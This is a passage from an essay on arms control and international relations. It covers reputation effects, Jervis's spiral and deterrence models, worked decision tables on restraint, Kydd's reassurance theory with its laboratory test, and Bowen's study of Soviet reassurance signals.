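B's conclusion can be rational. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, describe formal models in which the defender knows how much a war would harm it, while the challenger knows only a range. Suppose B thinks war would do A between 0 and 10 units of harm, with every figure equally likely, and demands something A values at 4 units. If A considers only this demand, it will concede if the harm would be more than 4 and resist if it would be less. If A concedes, B learns that the harm would be between 4 and 10, so B's average estimate rises from 5 to 7. B can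 then make another demand of the same size without any risk of war. If A resists, the estimate falls to 2. A defender that foresees this has a reason to resist a demand it would otherwise have granted.

Historical studies have found surprisingly few leaders who judge a state's threats by its past behaviour. Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, examined German decisions during the crises of the 1930s, the cases that did most to popularise the idea that leaders do this. He found that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany, regardless of whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from American behaviour in less important regions.

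Jonathan Mercer offered a psychological explanation. Leaders tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances, so they do not expect it to retreat again when circumstances differ. They attribute firmness, which they dislike, to the adversary's character. A state could therefore gain a reputation among its adversaries for resolve, but not for weakness.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that these studies looked for evidence of reputation too late. A past retreat changes what other governments think a state cares about. By the time a crisis begins, officials may say only that the state has little interest in the issue, without mentioning how they came to think so. Before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, its leaders discussed Suez and Rhodesia, and its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned from these precedents that Britain would not respond with force. A researcher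 who studied only the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would have found no direct sign of these precedents.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea more widely by checking whether countries with bad reputations faced more new challenges, using a dataset of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. They scored a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and reduced the score by a tenth each year until it reached zero after a decade.

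| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with no yielding in ten years | More than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country had been in | More than twice as likely |
| The same, counting only challengers to whom it had not yielded | About 60 per cent more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, and faces a new challenge over territory | More than fifteen times as likely |
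| No military victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | About 50 per cent more likely |

The effect persisted when a new leader took office. It also held in comparisons of each pair of countries only with itself at other times, which remove any permanent difference between pairs. But there were only about a dozen incidents a year worldwide, so a challenge from any particular country was unlikely even at double the risk.

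These results fit the deterrence model, but reputation is not the only possible explanation. A government in temporary trouble at home might both give way and attract challengers, even if nobody drew any conclusion from its retreat. The very large effect for territory may partly reflect old claims that the first concession left unsettled. A country that gives up land may also be easier to attack afterwards, which is the danger the MIT handout described.

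A retreat can make a state more likely to stand firm the next time. In 1975, soon after the American defeat in Vietnam, Cambodia seized the American cargo ship *Mayaguez*. Jervis observed that the United States was eager to use force to free the ship because it wanted to show that it would still defend its interests. Governments that expect this reaction may be more cautious after another state retreats. He compared the problem to poker, where a player caught bluffing may look like a habitual bluffer or like someone who no longer dares to bluff. In 1982 he did not think anyone knew enough to say when people would draw each inference.

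Researchers have narrowed the disagreement since then. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review article, describes recent books as a step towards consensus that reputation matters, and asks when it matters most. A critic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks accepted that a country's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States therefore had to intervene in one country to coerce another.

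This evidence bears only indirectly on arms control. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied countries that gave way in military disputes, which is closer to disarming under threat than to signing a treaty that limits both sides. When a state gives up weapons in exchange for equal cuts, its rival can attribute the decision to what the state got in return. The effect was also weaker across issues. Countries that had yielded over something other than territory were not clearly more likely to face a new territorial challenge, so even a one-sided concession in arms talks may not lead a rival to expect the state to give up land.

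## How the picture of the adversary decides what restraint is expected to do

Jervis argued in 1968 that people who disagree over the two models mostly disagree about what a particular state wants. He was writing about the American debate over the Soviet Union, and he rejected the views of scholars who attributed it to conflicting moral values or to different methods of analysis.

Jervis mainly criticized the spiral theorists of the time. Their case depended on the assumption that the Soviet Union basically accepted the status quo and acted aggressively out of fear of the West, although they presented it as a general case and drew on psychology and Richardson's mathematics. Jervis found little or no evidence for this assumption in their work. A deterrence theorist who assumes without evidence that the rival is expansionist makes the same mistake.

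If Jervis is right, one person can recommend firmness towards one state and conciliation towards another without contradiction, as Churchill did. He had opposed concessions to Hitler, but in 1945, as Jervis records in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), he told the House of Commons that it must be possible to give Russia "the security she is entitled to have" while restoring Poland's independence.

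What people believe about states in general probably still affects how they see a particular one. In *How I Got Here* (2020), Jervis recalled that he began his work on the two models with a strong bias towards deterrence, and that studying theory, perception and a wide range of historical cases gave him more sympathy for the spiral model. Much of that reading had nothing to do with the Soviet Union.

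### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose a government must choose between restraint and a build-up without knowing what its rival wants. It scores the four possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | The rival is a security seeker | The rival is expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | +10 | −20 |
| **Build-up** | −4 | −2 |

Restraint gains 10 against a security seeker because both sides save money and become less hostile, but it loses 20 against an expansionist state that takes advantage of it. A build-up costs 2 in money whatever the rival is like, and it loses another 2 against a security seeker because it frightens the rival.

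Let p be the chance that the rival is a security seeker. The expected value of restraint is 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. The expected value of a build-up is −4p − 2(1 − p), or −2p − 2. The two are equal when 32p = 18, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above 0.5625.

Two officials who accept every figure in the table will recommend opposite policies if one puts p at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. For the first, restraint is worth 4 and a build-up −3.6. For the second, restraint is worth −14 and a build-up −2.4. Neither will persuade the other by explaining how deterrence or spirals work, because they already agree about that.

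People who disagree about the theory would use different figures. Richard Perle, who thought that arming against a peaceful rival merely wasted money, would replace the −4 with −2, which raises the threshold to 0.6. Someone who thought that spirals often end in war might replace the −4 with −20, which lowers the threshold to 0.375. Neither change would affect the two officials' recommendations. In this example, the theoretical dispute affects the choice of policy only for people who are fairly unsure about the rival.

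Verification can change the policy too. If inspectors or satellites would detect cheating early enough for the government to rearm, its loss from exploitation might be 8 instead of 20. Restraint is then worth 18p − 8, and the threshold falls to 0.3. An official who puts p at 0.4 would previously have preferred a build-up, worth −2.8, to restraint, worth −8. Restraint is now worth −0.8, so the official prefers it. The official at 0.2 still prefers a build-up.

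Verification lowers the amount of trust that restraint requires, but it does not show what the rival wants. The official still puts the probability that the rival is not expansionist at 0.4. Even if inspectors find no violations for years, an expansionist state may be complying only because it expects that they would catch a violation.

People can easily forget this once an agreement is working. Jervis warned in 1968 that states which suddenly discover an important common interest tend to overestimate how much else they have in common. He thought Americans were especially prone to this mistake, at least before 1950, because they believed they could cooperate only with "good" states. The British, who were used to limited cooperation with all sorts of governments, found the mistake easier to avoid.

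The worked example also treats p and the four outcomes as separate judgements, but people rarely make them separately. Jervis noticed that Americans who supported a ban on nuclear tests tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that further testing would bring only limited technical improvements, and that a ban would make peace more likely. Opponents tended to reject all three beliefs, although the harm from fallout has no logical connection with the prospects for peace.

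He found the same pattern in Finland in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded a military base there. Finns who thought that granting it would be disastrous also thought the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm. Those who thought Finland could tolerate the loss also expected the Soviets to fight for the base.

When someone's beliefs all support the same policy, the decision is easier because there are no trade-offs to weigh. Such beliefs can also be correct, and Jervis thought the conciliatory Finns were probably right on both points. But he advised officials to be suspicious when unrelated considerations all support the same policy. In the example, someone who puts p high is also likely to put the gain from restraint above 10 and the loss below 20. This takes them further from the threshold than their estimate of the rival alone would justify.

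### Why evidence seldom settles the matter

Officials with different estimates of a rival may not come to agree by watching its behaviour. After more than three decades of American research and political argument about the Soviet state, RAND (1982), a research institute working for the US Defense Department, judged that opinion was probably more divided than ever.

Jervis compared the difficulty of judging an adversary to looking at a ball with one eye closed. A nearby golf ball, a baseball further away and a basketball further still can all produce the same image on the retina. The image alone does not show which ball it is, so an observer can guess wrong without distorting anything. He thought such cases were rare in ordinary vision but frequent in international politics, where useful clues are mixed with noise and deliberate deception. A view that later proves wrong may even have had more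 evidence behind it at the time than the correct one.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 can support both readings, depending on how far back one traces the motives of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. At first the crisis looks like a product of the security dilemma, since he was worried about the safety of both Cuba and the Soviet Union. But research that Jervis cites suggests that he also wanted the missiles to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which looks like an offensive motive. His reasons for caring about West Berlin look defensive, however, since he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, limit American subversion in Eastern Europe and shore up the East German government.

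An observer may also know what a state did without knowing how risky its leaders thought the action was. When North Korea attacked South Korea in 1950, Western leaders concluded that Stalin was willing to run high risks to expand the Communist world. According to Jervis, Stalin had authorised the invasion only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Willingness to run risks is part of what distinguishes an expansionist state, so by misjudging what Stalin expected, Western leaders also misjudged what kind of rival he was.

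Different parts of a government may also rely on different evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* found that political leaders gave great weight to their personal impressions of foreign leaders, while intelligence agencies focused on the rival's military forces. A cut in weapons might therefore impress the analysts more than the leaders they advise.

People also judge an offer partly by who makes it. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought it irrational of Westerners to distrust a proposal because the Soviets had praised it. Jervis thought this distrust was logical if a person had good reason to think the Soviet Union aggressive. But then even a sincere Soviet offer of restraint will do little to change that person's opinion.

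### Dulles and the Soviet troop cuts

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, became the standard example of an official whose opinion of a rival almost no evidence could change. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) started from the idea that decision-makers act on their image of another state, whether or not it is accurate, and analysed Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union. When Dulles thought that Soviet behaviour had become less hostile, he attributed the change to Soviet weakness and failure, and his general opinion of the country stayed just as bad.

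Political scientists say that a person who believes a rival is hostile by nature has an "inherent bad faith" image of it. Such a person takes friendly behaviour as either a trick or a sign that the rival is in trouble. The rival's restraint can then have the opposite effect from the one the spiral model predicts. To someone who thought the Soviet Union had become less aggressive because it was weak, the sensible response was to keep up the pressure that had weakened it.

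The American reaction to the troop cut that Moscow announced in 1956 followed this reasoning. Dulles remarked that he preferred Soviet men to stay on sentry duty, where they could not help to build nuclear weapons. A newspaper comment reproduced by Taiwan Today said he was not joking. It argued that the Soviets needed the men to build new weapons, strengthen their economy and extend their influence in uncommitted countries, which would make the cut evidence of a greater Soviet threat.

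That conclusion had some basis, because a discharged soldier can work in a weapons factory. But a larger army would also have looked threatening, so neither a cut nor an increase could count in the Soviet Union's favour. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes this kind of argument as one whose advocate can reinterpret any challenge as support. The article finds the pattern in Dulles's responses to Soviet disarmament efforts and to the "peace offensive" that followed Stalin's death.

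Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, concludes that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but not until 1956, three years after Stalin died. Holsti and the article on rhetoric also rely on public statements, and a secretary of state who wants allies and Congress to keep paying for defence has reasons to sound more certain than he is.

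The delay may be partly due to how the evidence arrived. Jervis suggested that people find it easier to keep an image when contradictory information comes bit by bit than when it comes all at once, because they can dismiss each piece as minor or as an exception. If so, a state that makes ten small gestures over ten years may change fewer minds than one that makes all ten at once.

### Deciding in advance what would count

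Jervis's remedy was for people to commit to a test of their views before the evidence comes in. Domsalla, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a set of study notes on Jervis's 1976 book, quotes his advice that people debating policy should ask what behaviour by the adversary they would take as evidence against their own view. An official who thinks the rival is expansionist might say that he would change his mind if it withdrew its tanks from the border. If the tanks leave, he has to lower his estimate of the danger or explain why he proposed a bad test. Someone who thinks the rival is frightened should also say what would count as aggression.

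Dulles did something like this in May 1956, after the Soviet Union announced that it was willing to help reduce tension between Israel and the Arab states. JTA's *Dulles Says Moscow's Intentions on Arab-israel Issue Will Be Tested* (1956) reports that he said the test would be how the Soviets responded to a coming resolution in the UN Security Council. An act is informative about a state's wider aims only if an expansionist state would have been less willing to take it. This test was weak because an expansionist state could have supported the resolution without giving up much.

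Stating a test is also hard. Jervis admitted that precise predictions require a good deal of knowledge, and that most scholars of international relations could not say exactly what followed from their own theories.

Jervis also advised governments to employ people who would argue for unpopular interpretations, preferably people who believed them. In 1962, ships with unusually large hatches rode high in the water on their way to Cuba, so their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice that this suggested missiles. He wanted officials to search just as hard for signs in North Vietnam's statements that it was willing to negotiate. The "Red Team" that Dodge proposes would challenge only the assumptions behind arms control, so by Jervis's standard it would need a counterpart to challenge the assumptions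 behind an arms buildup.

In the 1976 book, he also advised estimating how the rival will respond if one's image of it is wrong. In the worked example, this means filling in both columns of the table. Supporters of restraint tend to dwell on the +10 and supporters of a build-up on the −20, but each side also needs a figure for the rival it does not expect to face.

### Rivals that are both ambitious and afraid

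The table has another limitation, which is that it allows for only two kinds of rival. In 1992 Glaser argued that a state's ambition and its fear are separate characteristics, so there are four basic types:

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not expansionist** | Neither model applies. The state has little reason to attack. | The spiral model applies. |
| **Expansionist** | The deterrence model applies. | Both models apply. |

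Glaser thought the most important omission from Jervis's two models was the insecure expansionist state, which fears its neighbours and also wants their land. Because such a state has both motives, one analyst could prove that it is afraid and another that it is greedy, without the first showing that it is harmless or the second that it would ignore reassurance.

A state driven by both greed and fear may attack whether its opponent arms or disarms. Suppose it attacks when its greed and fear together exceed the expected cost of attacking. If its greed is 6, its fear is 5 and the cost is 10, it attacks, because 11 exceeds 10. If its opponent builds offensive weapons, the cost might rise to 12, but fear might rise to 8, and the state still attacks, because 14 exceeds 12. If the opponent disarms unilaterally, fear might fall to 3 and the cost to 7, and the state still attacks, because 9 exceeds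 7.

Two other policies succeed. If the opponent strengthens only its defences, the cost rises to 12 while fear stays at 5, and the state holds back because its motives total 11, less than the cost. If the two sides agree to limit offensive weapons and keep their defences, fear falls to 3 while the cost stays at 10, and the state holds back because its motives total only 9. These figures are also invented, but they show why a choice between "more weapons" and "fewer weapons" can be the wrong one for this type of rival, since the kind of weapon matters more than the number.

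Glaser observed that the view that a rival is both insecure and expansionist can lead to the same policies as uncertainty about which model applies. Both call for a defence that would stop an ambitious state without alarming a frightened one. If such a defence is available, a government that cannot determine its rival's aims may not need to.

Sometimes a state cannot deter a rival's ambition without also increasing its fear. During the Cold War, some American strategists argued that the United States needed nuclear superiority to make its promise to defend distant allies believable. If they were right, the forces needed to deter the Soviet Union would also have made it more afraid. Glaser did not think offensive forces always have this effect. A rival may see that a state needs them, or may attribute them to domestic politics or a desire for bargaining chips. But he thought a rival was more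 likely to suspect bad intentions when the state could have protected itself without offensive forces.

Each of Glaser's categories is also a matter of degree. A mildly greedy state may give up expansion to avoid small losses, while an extremely greedy one may accept enormous losses to expand. He noted that fear cannot always be measured on one scale, because a small threat to something vital and a large threat to something secondary may call for different responses.

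Glaser also suggested that restraint may work by changing who holds power in a rival's government rather than by changing the rival's mind. He cited a suggestion by the political scientist Jack Snyder that negotiations over conventional forces could help civilians gain a larger role in Soviet defence policy, which the military had dominated. Jervis's later account of Soviet forces in Europe gives this some support. He thought the Soviet Union kept an offensive posture that harmed its own security because few civilian leaders knew much about it and Leonid Brezhnev did not want to challenge the generals. An official who treats the Soviet Union as a single actor would overlook this possibility.

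### What the rival thinks of itself

Glaser's types describe what a state wants and fears. Van Evera also considered how the state sees its own conduct. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout for his course lists four conditions that affect whether carrots or sticks will work: whether the rival is an aggressor, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether it could use its gains to take more. For the first two, the handout covers both what is true and what the rival believes.

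Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one. Such a state is only testing whether others have discovered its plans, and when they stand firm, it learns that they have. But the handout describes "neurotic Wilhelmine states", named after Kaiser Wilhelm II's Germany, which forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it. A state like this sees resistance as unprovoked hostility, so conciliation may be safer even though the state is an aggressor.

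Whether the rival believes its claim is legitimate also matters. If it sincerely does, it is less likely to see a concession as weakness and more likely to see a refusal as an injustice, even if the claim is illegitimate. An outsider's correct judgement that the claim is worthless therefore does not predict how the rival will react.

Van Evera's conditions apply less directly to arms control than to territory. An equal limit on weapons gives the rival nothing it can use to take more, unless the limited weapons were protecting only one side.

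The two models can also describe stages of the same conflict. In his notes on spirals, also published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera considers a state that bullies another because it thinks the other is cowardly. It may have formed this opinion after being appeased, as the deterrence model predicts, and its bullying may then start a spiral. He expects such a spiral to develop slowly or not at all, because the bully knows it is doing harm and resistance soon disproves its belief.

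### Security seekers that restraint cannot reassure

Even a rival that wants only safety may not become friendlier when its opponent shows restraint. Jervis described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up the chance to expand in return for safety but cannot find an arrangement that makes both safe at once. The obstacle may be the available technology, fear that the other side is becoming relatively stronger, events that neither side controls, or how much each side needs in order to feel secure.

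Suppose each state feels safe only if its army is at least 10 per cent larger than the other's. No pair of armies can satisfy both, however sincerely they want peace. If each would feel safe with an army at least 80 per cent as large as the other's, equal armies would satisfy both, as would a range of unequal ones. If A needs 110 per cent of B's army and B needs only 80 per cent of A's, they can still agree, as long as A's army is between 1.1 and 1.25 times the size of B's.

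Some governments have beliefs that make their security requirements impossible to meet. A minister of Catherine the Great of Russia claimed, "that which stops growing begins to rot", and a state that believes this cannot feel safe within its existing borders. Henry Kissinger, later the American secretary of state, argued that revolutionary governments disrupt international politics less because they are naturally aggressive than because nothing can reassure them. At the extreme, a state feels threatened by the mere existence of a different kind of society.

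Events outside a rival's control can have the same effect. Jervis thought that American motives in the Cold War were essentially defensive, and that the United States would gladly have kept the world as it was. But revolutions in Asia and Africa kept changing it, often without Soviet instigation. American leaders feared that each loss would lead to others, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis concluded that these efforts were indistinguishable in effect from expansionism.

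He concluded that trying to conciliate a state that cannot be reassured is as fruitless and dangerous as trying to appease an aggressor, even when the state's motives are defensive. An ordinary security dilemma rests on mistrust, so historians can find occasions when better diplomacy might have transformed relations, but a deep security dilemma offers no such occasions.

In the worked example, p should therefore be the chance that the rival is a security seeker that restraint can reassure. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that its rival wants only safety, but thinks that a quarter of such states cannot be reassured. If those states respond to restraint and to a build-up as an expansionist state would, p is 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.525. This is below the original threshold of 0.5625, so unverified restraint is no longer the better choice, even though the government still believes that its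 rival is probably not an aggressor.

A deep security dilemma can end if governments change their minds about what they need. Jervis judged the Cold War as a whole to be at best a clash of social systems, but he thought the nuclear competition was partly an exception. He found that after the mid-1960s, when both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, leaders on both sides were driven mainly by fear of falling behind. As long as they tried to protect themselves by getting ahead, neither could be satisfied without alarming the other. Mutual security became possible when both were willing to give up the hope of superiority in return for arrangements that also denied it to the other side.

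## Whether restraint can reveal a rival's intentions

A government may change its view of a rival's intentions after the rival accepts or refuses a limit on its weapons. If acceptance makes the rival look less dangerous, arms control could cause détente even between states that initially distrust each other. Acceptance should reassure the government only if an expansionist state would have refused the same limit.

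### What a signature shows

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its rival is a security seeker. It proposes a limit that it expects security seekers to accept with probability 0.8 and expansionist states with probability 0.4. If the rival signs, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

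A more demanding limit might put off some security seekers and nearly all expansionist states. If a security seeker would accept it with probability 0.6 and an expansionist state with probability 0.1, a signature raises the estimated probability that the rival is a security seeker from 0.5 to 0.86. Political scientists call signing such a limit a costly signal, because an expansionist state would be less willing to do it than a security seeker. An observer who thinks both types are equally likely to sign learns nothing from a signature and stays at 0.5. Dulles was close to this position when he attributed Soviet restraint to weakness.

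A signature on either limit would raise the government's estimate that its rival is a security seeker above 0.5625, the point at which restraint became the better choice in the earlier example. But rivals would sign the more demanding limit only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the less demanding one. Four in ten security seekers would refuse the more demanding limit, and the government's estimate that a rival who refused was a security seeker would fall to 0.31. The offer improves relations only with rivals that accept it, and before the rival answers, the government cannot expect its estimate to rise on average, because the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out.

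Very low trust also takes more than one signature to repair. If the estimate starts at 0.1, the less demanding limit raises it to 0.18 and the more demanding one raises it to 0.4. A second, equally demanding limit would then raise it to 0.8, provided that having signed once did not make an expansionist state more likely to sign again.

### Why a build-up alarms an unbiased observer

The probabilities in this example are invented. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how such probabilities could follow from what states want and fear. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, each of two states knows whether it is greedy or security-seeking. Each gathers intelligence about the other, which is usually but not always right, and neither knows what the other's intelligence has found. A state is therefore unsure both what its rival wants and what its rival believes about it. Each state can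 attack in either of two rounds but can build weapons only in the first. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

Suppose that half of all states are security seekers and that intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time. State A is a security seeker with a favourable report on state B, so it puts the chance that B is also a security seeker at 0.8. If B is one, there is still a 0.2 chance that B has received a false report about A and is afraid. In the pattern of behaviour that produces a spiral, trusting security seekers hold back, while frightened security seekers and greedy states build. When A sees B build, its estimate becomes:

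(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.44

A's trust in B has fallen by almost half, although A has made no error. In Jervis's account, A becomes suspicious because it forgets that B may be afraid. Here A takes B's possible fear into account but still becomes suspicious, because every greedy state would have built weapons and only some security seekers would have.

The result depends on some security seekers being more trusting than others. If they all built weapons, A would learn nothing from B's build-up. If none did, a build-up would prove that B was greedy, and A would be right to fear B.

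Restraint is very informative in this pattern, because only a trusting security seeker would hold back. But frightened security seekers, which most need to reassure their rivals, build weapons. Kydd found that they can sometimes hold back too, especially if they are weak or if an arms race and a war would hurt them badly. Such a state has much to gain from calming its rival, and the weapons it gives up might not have saved it.

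Reassuring words are less useful. Kydd mentions a 1907 interview in which Kaiser Wilhelm II claimed that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. The claim required no sacrifice, and it only worsened relations with Britain. A concession without military value is also unconvincing, because a greedy state would readily make it. Kydd concludes that a persuasive concession must carry moderate risk.

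### Osgood's small steps

Osgood had made a practical proposal along these lines in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He saw the arms race as a series of threats that each provoked another, and he wanted to run it in reverse. One side would begin with various conciliatory steps, without waiting for a treaty, and would take larger risks only as the other side reciprocated. He called this Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. President Kennedy knew the book when he began his own initiative towards the Soviet Union in 1963.

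*Unilateral Initiatives*, a discussion of these proposals, explains that people who favoured such steps often assumed the two sides were too hostile to negotiate disarmament, so one of them had to go first. They accepted that going first was risky but thought a continued build-up was riskier. They did not necessarily want one side to disarm alone.

A step small enough to be safe may be too small to be convincing evidence of peaceful intentions. An aggressive Soviet Union could have matched several minor American gestures while it waited for a concession worth exploiting. Osgood proposed to deal with this by raising the risks gradually, but he could not say how large a step had to be before an aggressor would refuse to match it.

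### Kydd's theory of reassurance

Offensive realists believe that states can never be confident about one another's intentions and therefore have to compete for power. They doubt that any concession could reveal a state's intentions, an objection that *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes as a "Goldilocks problem". According to this objection, a convincing concession is too dangerous even for a security seeker when states are frightened, and when concessions are hard to exploit, they are so safe that an expansionist state will make them too.

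Kydd replied with a theory of reassurance that he published in 2000 and developed in a book five years later. Two states play the same game twice, and each time they choose whether to cooperate or compete. Yoder and Haynes illustrate their preferences with these payoffs:

| Outcome for the state | Security seeker | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
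| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Suppose each state sees only a 0.25 chance that the other is a security seeker. In a single round, a security seeker would compete, because its expected payoff is 0.25 from competing and −0.25 from cooperating. With two rounds, it can use the first to learn about its rival.

The value of this test depends on how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second. Suppose security seekers treat cooperation in the first round as proof that a state is one of them, and cooperate with it in the second. The total payoffs a state can then expect from its first move are:

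| First-round stakes (second round = 1) | Security seeker cooperates | Security seeker competes | Expansionist cooperates | Expansionist competes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

With stakes of 0.8, a security seeker cooperates and an expansionist state competes, so each reveals what it is. With stakes of 0.2, an expansionist state also does better by cooperating, so that it can exploit the other side's trust later, and cooperation no longer shows that a state is a security seeker. With stakes of 2, even a security seeker does better by competing.

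When the initial level of trust, t, is below 0.5, these payoffs separate the two types whenever the stakes lie between 2t and 2t ÷ (1 − 2t). If trust is 0.25, the range is from 0.5 to 1. Because there is always some such range, Kydd argued that genuine security seekers can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. But the range shrinks as trust falls. If trust is 0.1, it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, and a real government could easily miss it.

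The theory requires trustworthy states to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. This holds in the game because exploitation hurts both types equally, while only an expansionist state gives up something it wants by cooperating. It may not hold elsewhere, since a security seeker with an exposed border could lose more from a broken agreement than a powerful expansionist state would. If security seekers would accept a particular limit with probability 0.3 and expansionist states with probability 0.5, a state's signature should lower an observer's estimate of the probability that it is a security seeker from 0.5 to 0.375.

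### The model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts. They recruited 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. In each game, the experimenters paired two participants at random and gave each the payoffs of a security seeker or an expansionist state. Participants knew their own type and that the other person had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being a security seeker.

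In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting the other player, 33 cents if both competed and nothing if the other player exploited them. An expansionist earned $1 for exploiting the other player and 67 cents if both cooperated, with the other payoffs unchanged. The experimenters multiplied the first-round payoffs by a number between 0.2 and 2. Between the rounds, participants learned what the other player had done, guessed that player's type for a 50-cent prize and said how confident they were.

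The participants responded to the stakes as Kydd predicted. The share of security seekers among those who cooperated in the first round rose from less than 60 per cent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Participants also became more trusting when they saw someone cooperate at higher stakes. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round after a first round with middling stakes.

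But security seekers cooperated much less often than the model predicts, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that every pair of security seekers would cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the rate never rose much above 40 per cent at any level of stakes. The highest rate was 54 per cent, when initial trust was high and the first round was worth as much as the second. When initial trust was low, between 60 and 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Low trust therefore made reassurance harder, contrary to Kydd's claim that reassurance could succeed whatever the initial level of trust.

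Some of this caution was a mistake. In one condition with high trust, a security seeker could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in the first round and 65 cents by competing. Yoder and Haynes compared security seekers who competed when they should have cooperated with those who cooperated. When the other person cooperated, trust rose by 0.19 among those who had competed and by 0.25 among those who had cooperated. The competitors guessed the other person's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, and the cooperators 79 per cent. Playing more games did not noticeably change how people behaved.

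Yoder and Haynes take this as limited support for offensive realism as a description of how some people think, but not of how rational states have to behave, since many participants took the risk and were right to. Experienced officials might do better than students, but the students had a large advantage because the experimenters told them the true odds that the other person was a security seeker. Real governments argue about those odds, and their rivals do not have to reveal their type afterward, as players in the experiment did.

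### Nine Soviet signals

Archives can show how officials reacted when the stakes were real. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) studies nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States after Stalin's death. It first uses Soviet sources to establish that each attempt was sincere, then traces whether senior American officials believed it was.

| Soviet signal | Did American officials believe it was sincere? |
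|---|---|
| Arms control proposal of 10 May 1955 | No |
| Austrian State Treaty, which ended the occupation of Austria (1955) | No |
| Troop cut of 1956 | No |
| Troop cut of 1960 | Yes, but they remained wary of Soviet intentions |
| SALT I | Yes |
| Basic Principles Agreement, a code of conduct for the superpowers (1972) | No |
| Helsinki Accords on European borders, trade and human rights (1975) | Yes |
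| SALT II | Yes |
| Troop cut of 1988 | Yes, but they doubted that Gorbachev would stay in power |

The size of the Soviet state's sacrifice does not explain this pattern well, since giving up a position in Austria was a substantial sacrifice and American officials still did not believe the gesture. Bowen argues that they also considered who would bear the losses. A dictator can shift the losses from a failed policy onto the population, so a concession was more convincing when it put the leader's own position at risk.

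The Helsinki negotiations are his clearest example. Western European governments wanted the Soviet Union to accept freer movement of people and information, which the KGB feared would cause unrest at home. Henry Kissinger, who led American policy on the talks, had so little interest in them that he said, "they can write it in Swahili for all I care." By May 1975, however, Leonid Brezhnev's government had accepted almost all the Western demands, and Kissinger had become convinced that it was serious. He also noted that Brezhnev still had to "face his colleagues". But by then Kissinger also hoped to use the talks as leverage over SALT II, which gave him another reason to pay attention.

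Restraint can also fail to reassure a rival if the leader takes so much political risk that the rival doubts he will stay in power. In 1988 American officials thought Gorbachev was sincere but expected the army or hardliners to remove him.

Bowen's explanation does not fit every case. By his own account, Soviet leaders took political risks for the Basic Principles Agreement, and the Nixon administration barely noticed. Political risk can also be hard to see from outside. In 1956 an American envoy suggested to Nikita Khrushchev that the Soviet army would never accept a cut of a million men. Khrushchev answered that his government "would handle its generals". Bowen takes this as a sign that Khrushchev was willing to defy the generals, but an American could equally have concluded that they posed no danger to him.

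When officials believed the signal, arms control negotiations had the largest and most lasting effect on their view of Soviet intentions. Troop cuts had less effect, and some officials thought a smaller army would fight better on a nuclear battlefield. The 1960 case shows that belief in a rival's sincerity is not enough for détente, because an official can accept that a rival means to cut its army and still think it wants to expand.

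Five successes out of nine is not a general success rate, because Bowen chose the cases to include both successes and failures. He also chose only sincere signals, so his study cannot show how often American officials would have believed a false one, the mistake that people who accept the deterrence model fear most.

### When restraint looks like aggression

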